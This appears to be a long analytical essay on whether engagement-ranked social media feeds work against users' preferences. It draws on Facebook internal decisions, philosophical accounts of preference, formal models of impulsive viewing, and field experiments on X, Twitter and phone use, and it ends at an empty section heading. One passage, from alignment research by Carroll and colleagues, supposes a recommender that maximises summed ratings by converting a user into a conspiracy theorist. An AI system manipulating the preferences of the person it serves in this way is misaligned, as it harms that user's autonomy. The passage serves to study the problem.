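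A more direct proposal was to remove the boost for posts that Facebook expected people to reshare in long chains. The company did this for health and civic topics in spring 2020, after tests showed that it reduced false content. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, asked Zuckerberg to apply the change more widely. According to her memo, he was open to testing it, but the company would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". In this case a manager defended the target, which supports the earlier conclusion that the company is a better candidate for goal-directedness than the ranking model.

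The angry emoji is a case where a constraint worked. Its weight in Facebook's ranking had come down from 5 to 1.5 by September 2020, when Facebook told staff that it would soon be zero. Data scientists then found that users were getting less misinformation, disturbing material and graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook was unaffected. The platform therefore seems not to have depended on anger to keep people active, since the ranking does not seem to have replaced the lost posts with something equally provocative. Public relations also played a part in the decision, as the proposal mentions asking the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public.

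*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a field experiment on a short-video platform in China with over 400 million daily users. For a week in 2022, the platform ran a campaign of short videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers that it was late and they should go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it raised these videos' scores for a randomly chosen group of users until each had received one. Late-night use in the group rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign.

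The researchers think that the recommender system had been showing some people too few celebrity videos to learn that those people liked them. On this explanation, the reminder supplied the missing data, and the system learned from it as it would from any other video, because it had no information that this one was meant to make people leave. Later feeds then included more celebrity entertainment. The size of the effect calls for some caution, since only 18% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group.

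### The retention argument

The platforms' best reply to their critics is that a feed people dislike is bad for business. An employee in a Facebook training video said that people will probably leave an app that is bad for them. On this view, retention (whether people keep coming back) already ties engagement to satisfaction.

Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, give the best account of how companies see this. They held a day-long workshop with 18 people, including staff from seven large platforms, and compared what the participants said with public evidence. Their paper separates four things that people may mean when they say a platform maximises something:

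- the company's main goal, such as the number of daily users;
- a team's target for the next 6 to 12 months, which the company measures against users who don't get the team's changes;
- the results of the one- or two-week test that decides whether to launch a feature;
- the weights in the ranking formula.

The retention argument is about the company's main goal, but most complaints about clicks and comments are about the ranking formula. The argument answers those complaints only if the company corrects the formula when it conflicts with the main goal.

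Sometimes it does. Facebook removed some of its quality penalties for a random group of users, including those for clickbait and for "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show advertisements. After a month these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more posts viewed. After two years they were less active than everyone else. YouTube found something similar when it lowered the ranking of tabloid-style videos. Viewing fell by 0.5% in the first three weeks, but by three months it had overtaken that of a comparison group. (The longer-run gain was also about 0.5%, according to Goodrow.)

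Notifications are the other well-known case. Facebook's finding that more notifications eventually reduce use, mentioned in the first section, came from an experiment that could easily have ended too soon to show this. Analytics at Meta's *Notifications*, a post by the company's data scientists, says they kept sending some people only a few notifications for a year because they had a hunch that satisfaction would eventually show up in use. Instagram later chose notifications by how much difference each would make rather than how likely people were to click. Meta (2022) says this let it send far fewer with no decline in engagement.

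These examples may overstate how often long-run results differ from short-run ones. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most thought changes rarely help in the short run and hurt in the long run, or the reverse, and suspected that the literature overrepresents such cases because they are interesting. Netflix compared the results of 200 of its tests at two weeks and at two months, and would have made the same launch decision at both points in 95% of them.

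This finding suggests that engagement is usually a fair guide to retention, as the platforms maintain. But it also means that a company aiming for retention would seldom choose differently, so retention can't be doing much to correct engagement. The workshop did identify content quality, which many critics complain about, as an area where reversals are more common. Two months may also be too short, since Facebook's users without quality penalties were still ahead after one month but behind after two years.

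Retention also differs from satisfaction. Cunningham and colleagues cite strong evidence that engagement ranking brings people back more often than chronological order does. In a 2018 experiment, Facebook users given a partly chronological feed spent 3% less time on the platform after ten days, and their time was still falling when the test ended. This evidence shows which feed people return to, but they may return out of habit or because their friends are there.

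Facebook's own surveys gave conflicting results. In the summer of 2018 many users said that their feeds had got worse. Yet a comparison with people who had not received MSI ranking found 0.5% more users reporting the highest level of satisfaction, and a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being after six months. The comparison is better evidence about the ranking itself, but it can't detect the effect of publishers adapting to the ranking, because that affected both groups.

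The angry emoji is a harder case for the retention argument than any of these. Setting its weight to zero showed people less misinformation and violence and had no measurable effect on activity. If the company cared only about activity, it had no reason to make this change, and it didn't make it for about three years. Retention can protect people from things that drive them away, but not from things they dislike and put up with.

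### Asking people, and letting them choose

A platform can try to close the gap by asking users about particular posts. Five of the seven platforms at the 2024 workshop already did this, with questions such as whether a post was worth the user's time. Several said that at least one of their models for predicting survey answers was correlated with long-term retention, though Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this. The predictions are also weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 with people's actual answers, so the model accounts for about 4% of the variation in them.

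The wording of the survey question also matters, because people who call a post enjoyable may not call it good for the world. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose the "good for the world" question because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. If so, the survey was partly a way to justify a decision the company had already made.

More recent work has mostly been a search for better predictors of whether users will come back. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a test from April to June 2025 at Pinterest, a service for collecting images and ideas, with about 12 million users in each group. The new ranking used predictions of which saved items people would revisit. Clicks on revisited items rose by 0.95% to 1.42%. These clicks are still a form of engagement, but they are closer to measuring usefulness than clicks on new items are, since people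 presumably return to a recipe because they intend to cook it.

*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) finds that saving items and exploring a subject in depth predicted long-term retention, while large amounts of shallow browsing were often a misleading signal. It also finds that people came back sooner after longer sessions, by a median of about 2.7 hours when it divided sessions at 20 minutes. This is only a correlation, and people with plenty of free time would both stay longer and return sooner. But a company that assumed longer sessions caused the earlier returns would have a new reason to keep people on the platform longer.

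Few people use the controls that platforms already offer, so letting users set the objective themselves would probably have a limited effect. Most companies at the 2024 workshop said that a few per cent of users do so, excluding choices about whom to follow. Defaults affect many more people. According to a 2021 Meta document, 0.72% of people hid the number of likes on posts when they had to choose to do so, but 35% left the numbers hidden when Meta hid them by default. A company that offers a healthier feed only as an option in a menu can therefore expect nearly everyone to stay on the old one.

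Language models might make such choices easier. Participants at the workshop speculated that users could describe what they wanted to see in ordinary words, and that models could judge the quality of posts more cheaply than human raters. But they doubted that people who don't press a button would write a sentence. Using a language model to understand posts better also doesn't in itself change the objective, because a platform could still use even a perfect understanding of every video to rank them by expected viewing time.

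### How retargetable is a platform?

Flint calls a system retargetable if a small change can give it a new target. By this standard, the ranking formulas are highly retargetable. When YouTube changed what it counted, it immediately lost a fifth of its views. Facebook put together new weights in about a month, and political parties on two continents noticed the change. Neither company had to rebuild its service or find new users.

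The company's goal changed much less. In April 2018 Facebook found that MSI was reducing the number of people in India who used its Android app each day. By the end of September it had put 11 countries on a mixture of MSI and recommended video. Early in 2019 the ranking team concluded that MSI was no longer an effective way to increase sessions (visits to the app) and that ranking public content was a better strategy. Facebook had presented meaningful interactions as an end in themselves, but it adjusted its use of MSI when the metric stopped bringing people back. As in the third section's free-cheese test, this change of behaviour is good evidence that MSI was a means to more frequent use, at least for the ranking team.

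The company chose the new objective in each of these episodes, so none was a proper experiment on the company's goal. YouTube said it expected longer viewing to bring in more revenue, and Facebook expected MSI to stop a decline that worried it. Changes that would have hurt the company too much may never have been tested, as Stepanov's memo suggests, so the record probably makes platforms look easier to redirect than they are. The published results are also selective. YouTube has released figures that reflect well on it, and most of what is known about Facebook's failures comes from documents that a critic took when she left the company.

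An objective imposed from outside would be a better test. The cap on children's daily time in Meta's settlement with the states comes closest, since Meta accepted it to end a trial. If Meta is mainly pursuing users' time, we would expect it to try to recover the lost minutes from adults or from features that the cap doesn't cover.

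## Which human preferences are at stake?

Critics who say the attention economy optimises against human preferences need to define preferences as something other than what people click. If clicks were preferences, a feed that raised clicks would satisfy more preferences, and the criticism would be false by definition. Philosophers and economists offer several other definitions, which can imply different preferences for the same person at the same time.

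### From choices to considered wants

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices alone, with no reference to mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the simplest version: a person regards X as at least as good as Y if she ever picks X when Y is also available. Most economists did not fully adopt this definition. People have preferences about things they can't choose, such as winning a lottery, and their choices can depend on what else is on offer. In the encyclopedia's example, a guest would rather stay for tea than go home, but leaves when his host offers cocaine as well.

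The company that runs a platform chooses which posts a user sees, so clicks can only show the user's preferences among those posts. A teenager who watches a prank video has not chosen it over her friends' photographs if the feed left them out.

An alternative to inferring preferences from clicks is to ask people what they prefer. Their answers, called stated preferences, can be treated as one more piece of behaviour or as reports by people who know their own minds better than an observer does. A survey has more authority than clicks only if its answers are treated as such reports.

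A more demanding notion is that of ideal preferences, which the philosopher Richard Arneson defined as what a person would want after thorough deliberation, with all the relevant information, in a calm mood and without mistakes in reasoning. This definition excludes preferences that depend on misinformation, because someone who enjoys a false health video would presumably not want it if she knew it was false. But ideal preferences are hard to work out, so accusing a company of frustrating them is hard to justify.

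Harry Frankfurt offered something between these two. In a 1971 paper he argued that people differ from other animals in having desires about their own desires. According to Pomona College course notes on the paper, a first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a particular first-order desire. Frankfurt cared most about second-order volitions, which are desires for a particular first-order desire to be the one that moves a person to act. A doctor might have a second-order desire to feel his addicted patients' cravings, in order to understand them, but no second-order volition, because he would not want those cravings to make him take drugs.

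Frankfurt compared three drug addicts. The unwilling addict wishes his craving did not move him but takes the drug anyway. The willing addict is delighted with his craving. The "wanton" addict has never considered whether he wants the craving to govern him. All three take the drug. Three people who scroll until one in the morning could differ in the same way, and the feed would frustrate a second-order volition in only one of them.

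It isn't obvious that second-order desires should be decisive. The Pomona notes question whether they are always what a person really wants, and why the hierarchy should stop at the second level. Suppose a man has grown up ashamed of his attraction to other men and wishes he didn't feel it. A feed that helped him suppress the attraction would serve his second-order desire, but many people would say it was working against him.

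### What twelve seconds of viewing can reveal

Brown builds on Frankfurt to argue that feeds frustrate second-order desires by design, because they rely on behaviour, which cannot reveal those desires. The economist Amartya Sen made the general point about behaviour in the 1970s. Someone watching a smoker light a cigarette can't tell whether the smoker is enjoying a reward or ashamed of having bought another pack.

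Brown imagines skipping one video and stopping at the next for twelve seconds. He may enjoy videos like the second one. It may have caught his eye even though he has no preference between the two, or would rather see more like the first. He may think both are a waste of time and want something else. He may have hated the second, or his spouse may have started talking to him. The system records the same twelve seconds in all six cases and is likely to recommend more videos like the second.

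This argument is convincing about a single viewing, but a longer record can contain some evidence of second-order desires. Contented users rarely keep deleting and reinstalling an app, or set limits on their own screen time. Most participants in an experiment that Brown cites did set such limits. It is safer to conclude that clicks and viewing time are poor evidence of what people want to want, and that other behaviour may be better evidence.

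Brown also thinks that recommendations can help people discover what they want. Ellie House, a BBC journalist, realised that she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines and Spotify suggested a playlist it called "sapphic". The philosopher Casey Doyle objects that people who ask an algorithm about their own minds are giving up the job of making up their minds. Brown replies that the recommendations prompted House to ask a question, which she answered for herself rather than deferring to them.

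Brown is more worried that people will misread their feeds. In one of his imaginary cases, Farah, a progressive Muslim, sees many posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she behaves like one, so she starts seeing less of her conservative relatives. But the system may have chosen the posts because of where she lives. He therefore wants platforms to explain their recommendations.

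The House case complicates another popular remedy, giving users more control. If she had specified everything she wanted to see, she probably wouldn't have asked for sapphic playlists. Brown thinks platforms could reduce this problem by telling users which groups' tastes resemble theirs and asking whether they want to see more. Even so, a feed cannot simply follow a person's considered preferences if she forms some of them in response to the feed.

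### A user with two selves

A company that wants only to please its users can still harm them by misreading their behaviour. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a company to the host of a party. A guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips, so the host refills the bowl, but the guest was hoping the host would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been right.

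Their model divides a user into a deliberate self and an impulsive self, and treats the deliberate self's preferences as her real ones. A visit to a video app works as follows:

1. The deliberate self decides whether to open the app. Each video she wants is worth v to her on average, and watching any video costs her W, the value of what she could have done instead.
2. After each video there is a probability q that the deliberate self is still interested. Once her interest ends, further videos are worth nothing to her but still cost W each.
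3. Each video has a probability p of appealing to the impulsive self, in which case she goes straight on to the next one. The authors call this quality "moreishness".
4. When a video doesn't appeal to the impulsive self, the deliberate self regains control and can leave.

On average she watches 1 ÷ (1 − q) videos that she wants, followed by p ÷ (1 − p) that she doesn't. This gives two formulas:

Videos watched = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

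Net benefit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − W × p ÷ (1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, she doesn't open the app. The table shows what happens to one user under five feeds when W is 1.

| Feed | v | q | p | Videos watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Interesting for longer | 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| More moreish | 3 | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 5 |
| Padded | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
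| As moreish as she will accept | 3 | 0.8 | 10/11 | 15 | 0 |

Three of the changes double her viewing from 5 videos to 10. One doubles her benefit and the other two halve it, but a company that measured only average viewing would consider all three equally successful. If the company could change only the moreishness, it would keep increasing it until the last row, where she watches the most videos and the visit is worth nothing to her. If it went any further, she would suddenly stop opening the app, despite having been one of its most engaged users.

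In the model, retention also doesn't protect people from things they put up with, because the user keeps coming back as long as her benefit is above zero. With many users, the company would get an earlier warning, because people with better things to do would leave first. Longer sessions from fewer visitors would suggest that the feed had become too moreish.

Moreishness isn't always bad, since content that appeals to the impulsive self may also be more enjoyable on reflection. Suppose that v = 3 + 0.8p. In the original feed, raising p from 0 to 0.5 would then increase her benefit from 10 to 11. Beyond that point, the extra unwanted videos would outweigh the improvement, but she would keep watching more.

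Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising viewing comes close to maximising the user's benefit if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. When the two goals conflict, the feed that maximises viewing must either be more moreish than the best feed for the user or hold her interest for longer with less valuable videos. A padded feed does the latter, for example by stretching one short video's worth of material into a long series of tutorials. This wastes her time even though she isn't watching on impulse.

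Surveys could help a company find out which kind of feed it has. Among fairly long visits, users' ratings should rise with length if q is greater than p, and fall if p is greater than q. The company could then use its plentiful viewing data only where they are a good guide.

The model shows how more use can mean less benefit, but not how often this happens. It also assumes that a video is worth nothing once the deliberate self has lost interest, which someone who enjoys an aimless evening might dispute.

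### Looking far enough ahead

Users in this model can only stay or leave. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) asks whether they could do better by refusing some recommendations to influence later ones. In Shirali's model, a user's deliberate self decides whether to accept each recommendation, her impulsive self determines how long she spends on it, and the algorithm maximises the total time.

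One example is a woman who wants calm music while she works. She is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her and keep her listening for longer. Each time she accepts one of these songs, she gives the service a reason to play more of them, but refusing one means giving up something she would have enjoyed. If many other listeners want the singer, so that the service plays those songs by default, refusing is worthwhile only if:

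Number of recommendations she looks ahead > value of calm music ÷ (value of calm music − value of the singer)

Suppose a calm piece is worth 10 to her and one of the singer's songs is worth 8. Refusing a song loses her 8 now and gains her 2 on each later recommendation, so she breaks even after four later ones. Refusing is therefore worthwhile to her only if she looks more than five recommendations ahead, counting the present one. If the singer's songs were worth only 5, she would break even after one later recommendation. A listener who doesn't look far enough ahead will judge it best to accept every song, so the service keeps playing them.

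A button for signalling lack of interest can help, even if pressing it is a slight nuisance. Without one, a listener who accepts a song looks just like someone who wants more. Pressing the button lets her accept some songs and still show that she would rather hear something else, because the singer's fans have no reason to bother pressing it.

Suppose the singer's songs hold her attention for twice as long as calm ones, and she loses 1 by pressing the button. If she accepts slightly less than half of the songs, the service no longer gains by playing them to her. Her immediate loss falls from 8 to about 5, and she needs to look only 3.5 recommendations ahead. Her loss is smaller because she can enjoy some of the songs while telling the service to stop playing them.

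Shirali assumes that listeners know what each option is worth to them and that the algorithm knows how different kinds of listener behave. Both assumptions make steering easier than it would be in practice. The result also gives no reason to expect most people to make the effort to steer, and few use the controls that platforms already provide. If listeners with the same wishes are common enough, however, the service will play calm music from the start and nobody has to look ahead.

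### Preferences that don't stay still

Both models treat a user's deliberate preferences as settled, but some preferences may not exist until somebody asks about them. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often construct their preferences when asked about them. Brown's example is a lawyer who realises that she wants to be a painter only after a colleague asks whether she always saw herself working in law. Similarly, a survey that asks people whether they regret their screen time might create some of the regret they report.

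Deliberate preferences can also conflict with each other. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man with a device in his body that causes pain. Each week he can turn it up by one imperceptible step in return for $10,000, but he can never turn it down. Every step seems worth taking, yet he may end up in so much pain that he would give back all the money to return to zero. Similarly, even without acting on impulse, a person might prefer one more short video to stopping each time she considers it, and still prefer an hour's sleep to the thirty videos she ends up watching.

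Some stated preferences are partly aspirational. A user who asks for more foreign news and then skips every item may be giving in to temptation, or she may have asked because she would like to be someone who reads it. Brown accepts that aspirations are part of a person's authentic self. That may be right for a theory of authenticity, but it doesn't settle how much foreign news a feed should show a user who keeps skipping it.

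Acting on other people's reflective preferences also risks paternalism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers who identify welfare with satisfying preferences often "launder" those preferences first, leaving out any that are unimportant or badly informed. Paternalism is hard to avoid when someone else decides which ones to leave out. A company that hid celebrity gossip because it assumed viewers would reject it after calm reflection would be replacing their choices with its own guess.

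The objection is weaker when the user requested the restriction herself, but even then she may change her mind. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of Alice, who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order some, so the assistant has to go against either her earlier preference or her current one.

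The problem is worse if the system can influence the change. In another of their examples, a recommender can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. He rates such a recommendation at −100 before the change and +100 afterwards. If each recommendation is scored by his opinion at the time, the total is 0 after two and +100 after three. A system that maximises the total over three or more recommendations will therefore convert him.

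Judging everything by Bob's final opinion makes converting him to conspiracy theories look even better. Judging by his original opinion protects him if he disliked conspiracy theories at first. But if he already believed them when the system learned his preferences, the system would keep supplying them even after he changed his mind.

Satisfying an original preference can also lead to misery. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate being one. An assistant that served his ambition would encourage him to become a poet and then to remain one. Another possible standard is the preferences of the person he would have become if the system had left him alone. But by that standard, recommendations like those that led House to question her sexuality would get no credit for helping her understand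 herself.

They compare eight standards, and each either allows influence that people may not want or is so cautious that it would often have the system do nothing. They also point out that people's intuitions depend on the details of the example. If the recommender had taught Bob to love opera, many people would think his later opinion should count, even though the numbers could be exactly the same.

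Anyone who makes a claim about human preferences in general also has to combine those of different people. Personalisation avoids part of this problem, since one user can have calm music and another the singer. But a platform must still choose its default settings, and majority voting may not produce an answer. Suppose three users rank three possible defaults like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
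|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | Chronological | Friends first | Recommended |
| User 2 | Friends first | Recommended | Chronological |
| User 3 | Recommended | Chronological | Friends first |

Three users may rank three possible defaults so that, whichever one the company chooses, two of them would prefer one of the others. A vote also doesn't record how much people care. A feature might slightly please a million users and seriously harm a thousand, and whether it goes against "human preferences" would depend on how much weight each person gets. Critics of the attention economy would make a clearer accusation if they specified which users' preferences a feed frustrates and how many users that is.

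### The least that the accusation needs

Suppose a woman decides at nine in the evening to be asleep by eleven. At one in the morning she is still watching videos, and the next day she wishes she had stopped when she planned to. Her preferences before and after watching agree, so nobody has to guess what she would want under ideal conditions or decide for her that sleep is better than videos. Only her preference while watching is left out, because letting it decide the matter would bring back the definition of preferences as clicks.

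A person may have a wish about how she uses a service that she holds both before and after using it. This is about the weakest kind of preference that would still give meaning to the accusation that the attention economy optimises against human preferences. It allows for people who change their minds, because it counts only the wishes they still hold afterwards. Researchers can test for it by asking people before and after they use the service, though they would have to word the questions carefully.

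A system passes the test that Carroll and colleagues call unambiguous desirability if every version of the person, judging by her own standards, would do at least as well with it as without it. For a feed, having no system at all is too easy a comparison. The more moreish feed in the table gives its user a benefit of 5, which is better than having no app but worse than the 10 she got from the original. The accusation, adapted from this test, is therefore that a feed regularly leads to results that many of its users reject both before and afterwards, when the company could have offered another feed that served them better.

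This standard would not count Bob as wronged, because he is happy with his conspiracy theories now that he believes them. Critics who think the recommender wronged him need a stronger notion of preference and have to explain why his earlier opinion should outweigh his present one.

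## How far do engagement-ranked feeds depart from what users want?

Researchers have mostly tested separate parts of the claim that feeds work against what users want. Some compare the posts a feed promotes with what its users say they value or want to see. Others ask whether people use an app for longer than they planned, or would prefer a world without it. The gaps they find between what users want and what they get vary greatly in size, and ranking can't be the cause of all of them.

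### Users' values and the posts X promotes

X is a good place to study the effect of ranking because it has two main feeds. "Following" shows posts from accounts the user has chosen, while "For You" shows an algorithm's selection from those accounts and others. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) draws on data from 715 American users who installed a browser extension that recorded both feeds in September and October 2024. They also answered questions about 19 basic values, from humility to hedonism.

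A language model labelled the values that each post expressed. For posts from followed accounts, the researchers then calculated which values made a post more likely to reach the For You feed. They compared the results with users' own values using rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

The accounts people followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. The algorithm's selection from those accounts tended slightly the other way, at −0.15. Roughly, if two of the 19 values were picked at random, there would be about a 60% chance that followed accounts expressed more of the one the user ranks higher, and about a 45% chance that the algorithm's selection favoured it.

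| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm favoured | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| The same, in a repeat of the study | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

The algorithm's ranking was almost unrelated to Republicans' values and conflicted with Democrats' values. It ranked posts about rules, security and tradition higher and posts about caring for others lower, which may explain much of the difference between the parties. Members of both parties thought the algorithm matched their values better than it did.

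Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are the cause. People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but they may reply to a post to argue with it. X's 2023 code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, and the ratio was still ten to one in August 2026. An argument could therefore bring the user more posts like the one that provoked it. The evidence for this is thin, though, because the researchers had only 961 labelled likes, reposts and replies, from 149 people. About 65 of these were replies, if replies made up the same 6.8% share as they did of engagement in general. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a news article about the study, goes too far in reporting that users engage more with content they disagree with, since most likes and reposts went to content that fitted users' values.

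The −0.15 figure also doesn't show that the For You feed is the opposite of what people value. It describes which posts from followed accounts the algorithm favours. Those posts tend to fit the user's values to begin with, so the selection may still fit them, only less well. The figure also leaves out posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. And what people want from X may differ from what they value most, since a woman who ranks caring above pleasure may still open it for the jokes.

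Some of the same researchers let X users re-rank their own feeds by moving sliders for the 19 values (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, 2025). Among the 47 people who could adjust every slider, the new order agreed with X's on about 53% of pairs of posts, where two unrelated orders would agree on 50%. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that X's ranking doesn't reflect the values users want to see. But sorting the posts by length would probably also agree with X's order on about half the pairs. The researchers asked people to recognise the feed that matched their sliders, but didn't ask which feed they preferred. Across all the versions of the sliders, people recognised the matching feed 63% of the time, so the difference was often hard to see.

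### Asking about individual posts

A more direct method is to show people posts and ask whether they want more like them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, did this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and also obtained the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which set each came from.

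Users liked the algorithm's choices slightly better than the chronological feed's, by 0.06 standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much the ratings vary. Researchers usually call even 0.2 SD a small effect. But users rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 SD lower than the chronological ones. Those political tweets also expressed much more anger, by 0.75 SD, and readers' own anger was 0.37 SD higher.

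Because both sets of tweets came from the same person's account, the comparison partly answers the objection that people see angry posts because they follow angry people. But the algorithm may have led them to some of those accounts. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets, out of roughly 20, that each person most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But nearly all the improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents, and hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. A feed that gives people what they ask for may therefore be more one-sided. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, they avoided most of this problem. A platform would also have far more than 20 posts to choose from, perhaps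 including some civil ones from the other side.

The gap may be widest for news. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged their own news feeds. These feeds resembled an engagement-maximising feed less than random feeds did. Unlike the preferred tweets in the Twitter audit, they contained about as much material from across the political divide as the engagement feed did.

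All these comparisons assume that people can say what they want, which can be hard. For *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 400 people described their ideal feed on Bluesky, a social network that allows custom feeds. A language model then interviewed some of them about details they might have overlooked, such as how much sarcasm they wanted in a feed of light humour. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the feed based on the interview and 29% preferred the one based on their original description. People who received similar instructions without an interviewer were split almost evenly. Part of any gap between an engagement feed and the feed people first describe may therefore come from errors in their descriptions.

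### Changing what people see

Low ratings for some posts don't prove that people would be happier with a different feed. Researchers can now test this with browser extensions that re-order real feeds without the platform's help.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) altered the feeds of 1,256 X users during the American election campaign. They left the feeds unchanged for three days, then spent a week moving antidemocratic or hostile partisan posts down some people's feeds and adding such posts to others'. People who saw fewer of these posts rated their anger 5 points lower on a 100-point scale, and their sadness nearly 4 points lower. People who saw more of them reported similar increases in both. Neither change affected how calm or excited people felt, and the differences in anger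 and sadness had faded by the final survey.

The change had no statistically significant effect on how much people used X, or on how often they liked and reposted things. This fits Facebook's experience with the angry emoji. But the sample on X was too small to rule out a meaningful drop in engagement. People who saw fewer hostile posts reposted 0.46% of what they saw, against 0.74% in the comparison group. That difference is more than a third, though it could have been due to chance.

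A much larger experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), found that improving a feed in one respect can make it worse in another. For up to six months from September 2024, researchers compared the platforms' own ranking with five alternatives among 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X. The alternatives were designed mainly to reduce political hostility. Some promoted posts showing compassion or curiosity, and one added articles from reliable news sources.

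Political hostility fell slightly, but so did users' ratings of their experience, by 0.038 SD. Users evidently don't always prefer a feed that experts consider better for society. Most of the decline in ratings came from the version that added news and one that showed posts challenging political stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that bad news is unpleasant and that the new posts may have displaced some that users valued. The version that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones reduced hostility without significantly lowering satisfaction. The changes had no detectable effect on well-being.

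The effects on time spent were tiny and inconsistent. People spent about 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. If X's ranking had already maximised the time these people spent there on their computers, outsiders should not have been able to increase it. X may have been optimising for something else, or for phone users, whom the extension couldn't reach.

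*Compass* (2026) reports a test of a video feed in which people specify what they want to see more of and what they want to avoid. Its users saw more of what they had asked for, and spent a larger share of their viewing time on it, than people using another system that also filtered out unwanted videos. However, the analysis of how use changed over time covered only 15 people.

Switching ranking off has surprisingly little effect. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) report paying 4,965 American users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Moving to the algorithmic feed raised engagement by 0.14 SD among people who had previously used the chronological feed. Neither feed made people significantly more satisfied with their lives. Gauthier and colleagues also describe an experiment during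 the 2020 election, in which academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. These users engaged less and saw quite different political content, but their political attitudes didn't detectably change.

This is good evidence against the most dramatic claims about ranking, but weaker evidence that people were getting what they wanted, because a feed can annoy people without changing their politics.

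### More time than people planned

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) based their measure of overuse on the idea that someone who already used her phone exactly as much as she wanted would have no reason to lock herself out of it. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults and tracked their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

A randomly chosen group could set a daily time limit for each app. New limits took effect the next day, and in most cases people couldn't immediately override them. Nobody was paid to set limits, but 78% set ones that restricted their use and kept them through the final weeks. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

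The economists also tested whether using an app creates a habit. They offered another randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks, and use fell by 56 minutes a day. Using less now also makes people want less later, since use stayed 19 minutes a day lower for the three weeks after the payments ended and 12 minutes lower for the next three.

Habit compounds a lack of self-control, because giving in today increases tomorrow's temptation. Allcott and colleagues put both results into an economic model and estimated that, in the long run, people would use the apps 48 minutes a day less (31%) if they had no trouble sticking to their plans. More than half of that figure comes from the model rather than from the 22-minute reduction they observed. But they assumed that the limits completely solved the self-control problem, so the true figure is higher if people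 still gave in to temptation within their limits.

People varied widely around the average of 48 minutes. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, reports that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants, but more than 100 minutes for 13%. When asked how they would ideally have used their phones, about 42% of people wanted no change and about 40% wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth.

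Of these studies, this one comes closest to the case of the woman who plans to be asleep by eleven and is still watching videos at one. The participants chose their limits in advance and mostly still wanted them weeks later, so the limits reflected more than a passing resolution. But the experiment compared the same apps with and without a lock, so it doesn't show that a different ranking would have served people better. The six apps also included web browsers, and much of what people do in a browser doesn't involve a feed.

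There are reasons to be cautious about the exact percentage. The volunteers came from Facebook and Instagram adverts. The surveys helped them choose limits that matched their ideal use, so adding a timer to an app would probably achieve less on its own. The experiment also took place early in the pandemic, before short videos had spread to every major platform.

### Staying because everyone else does

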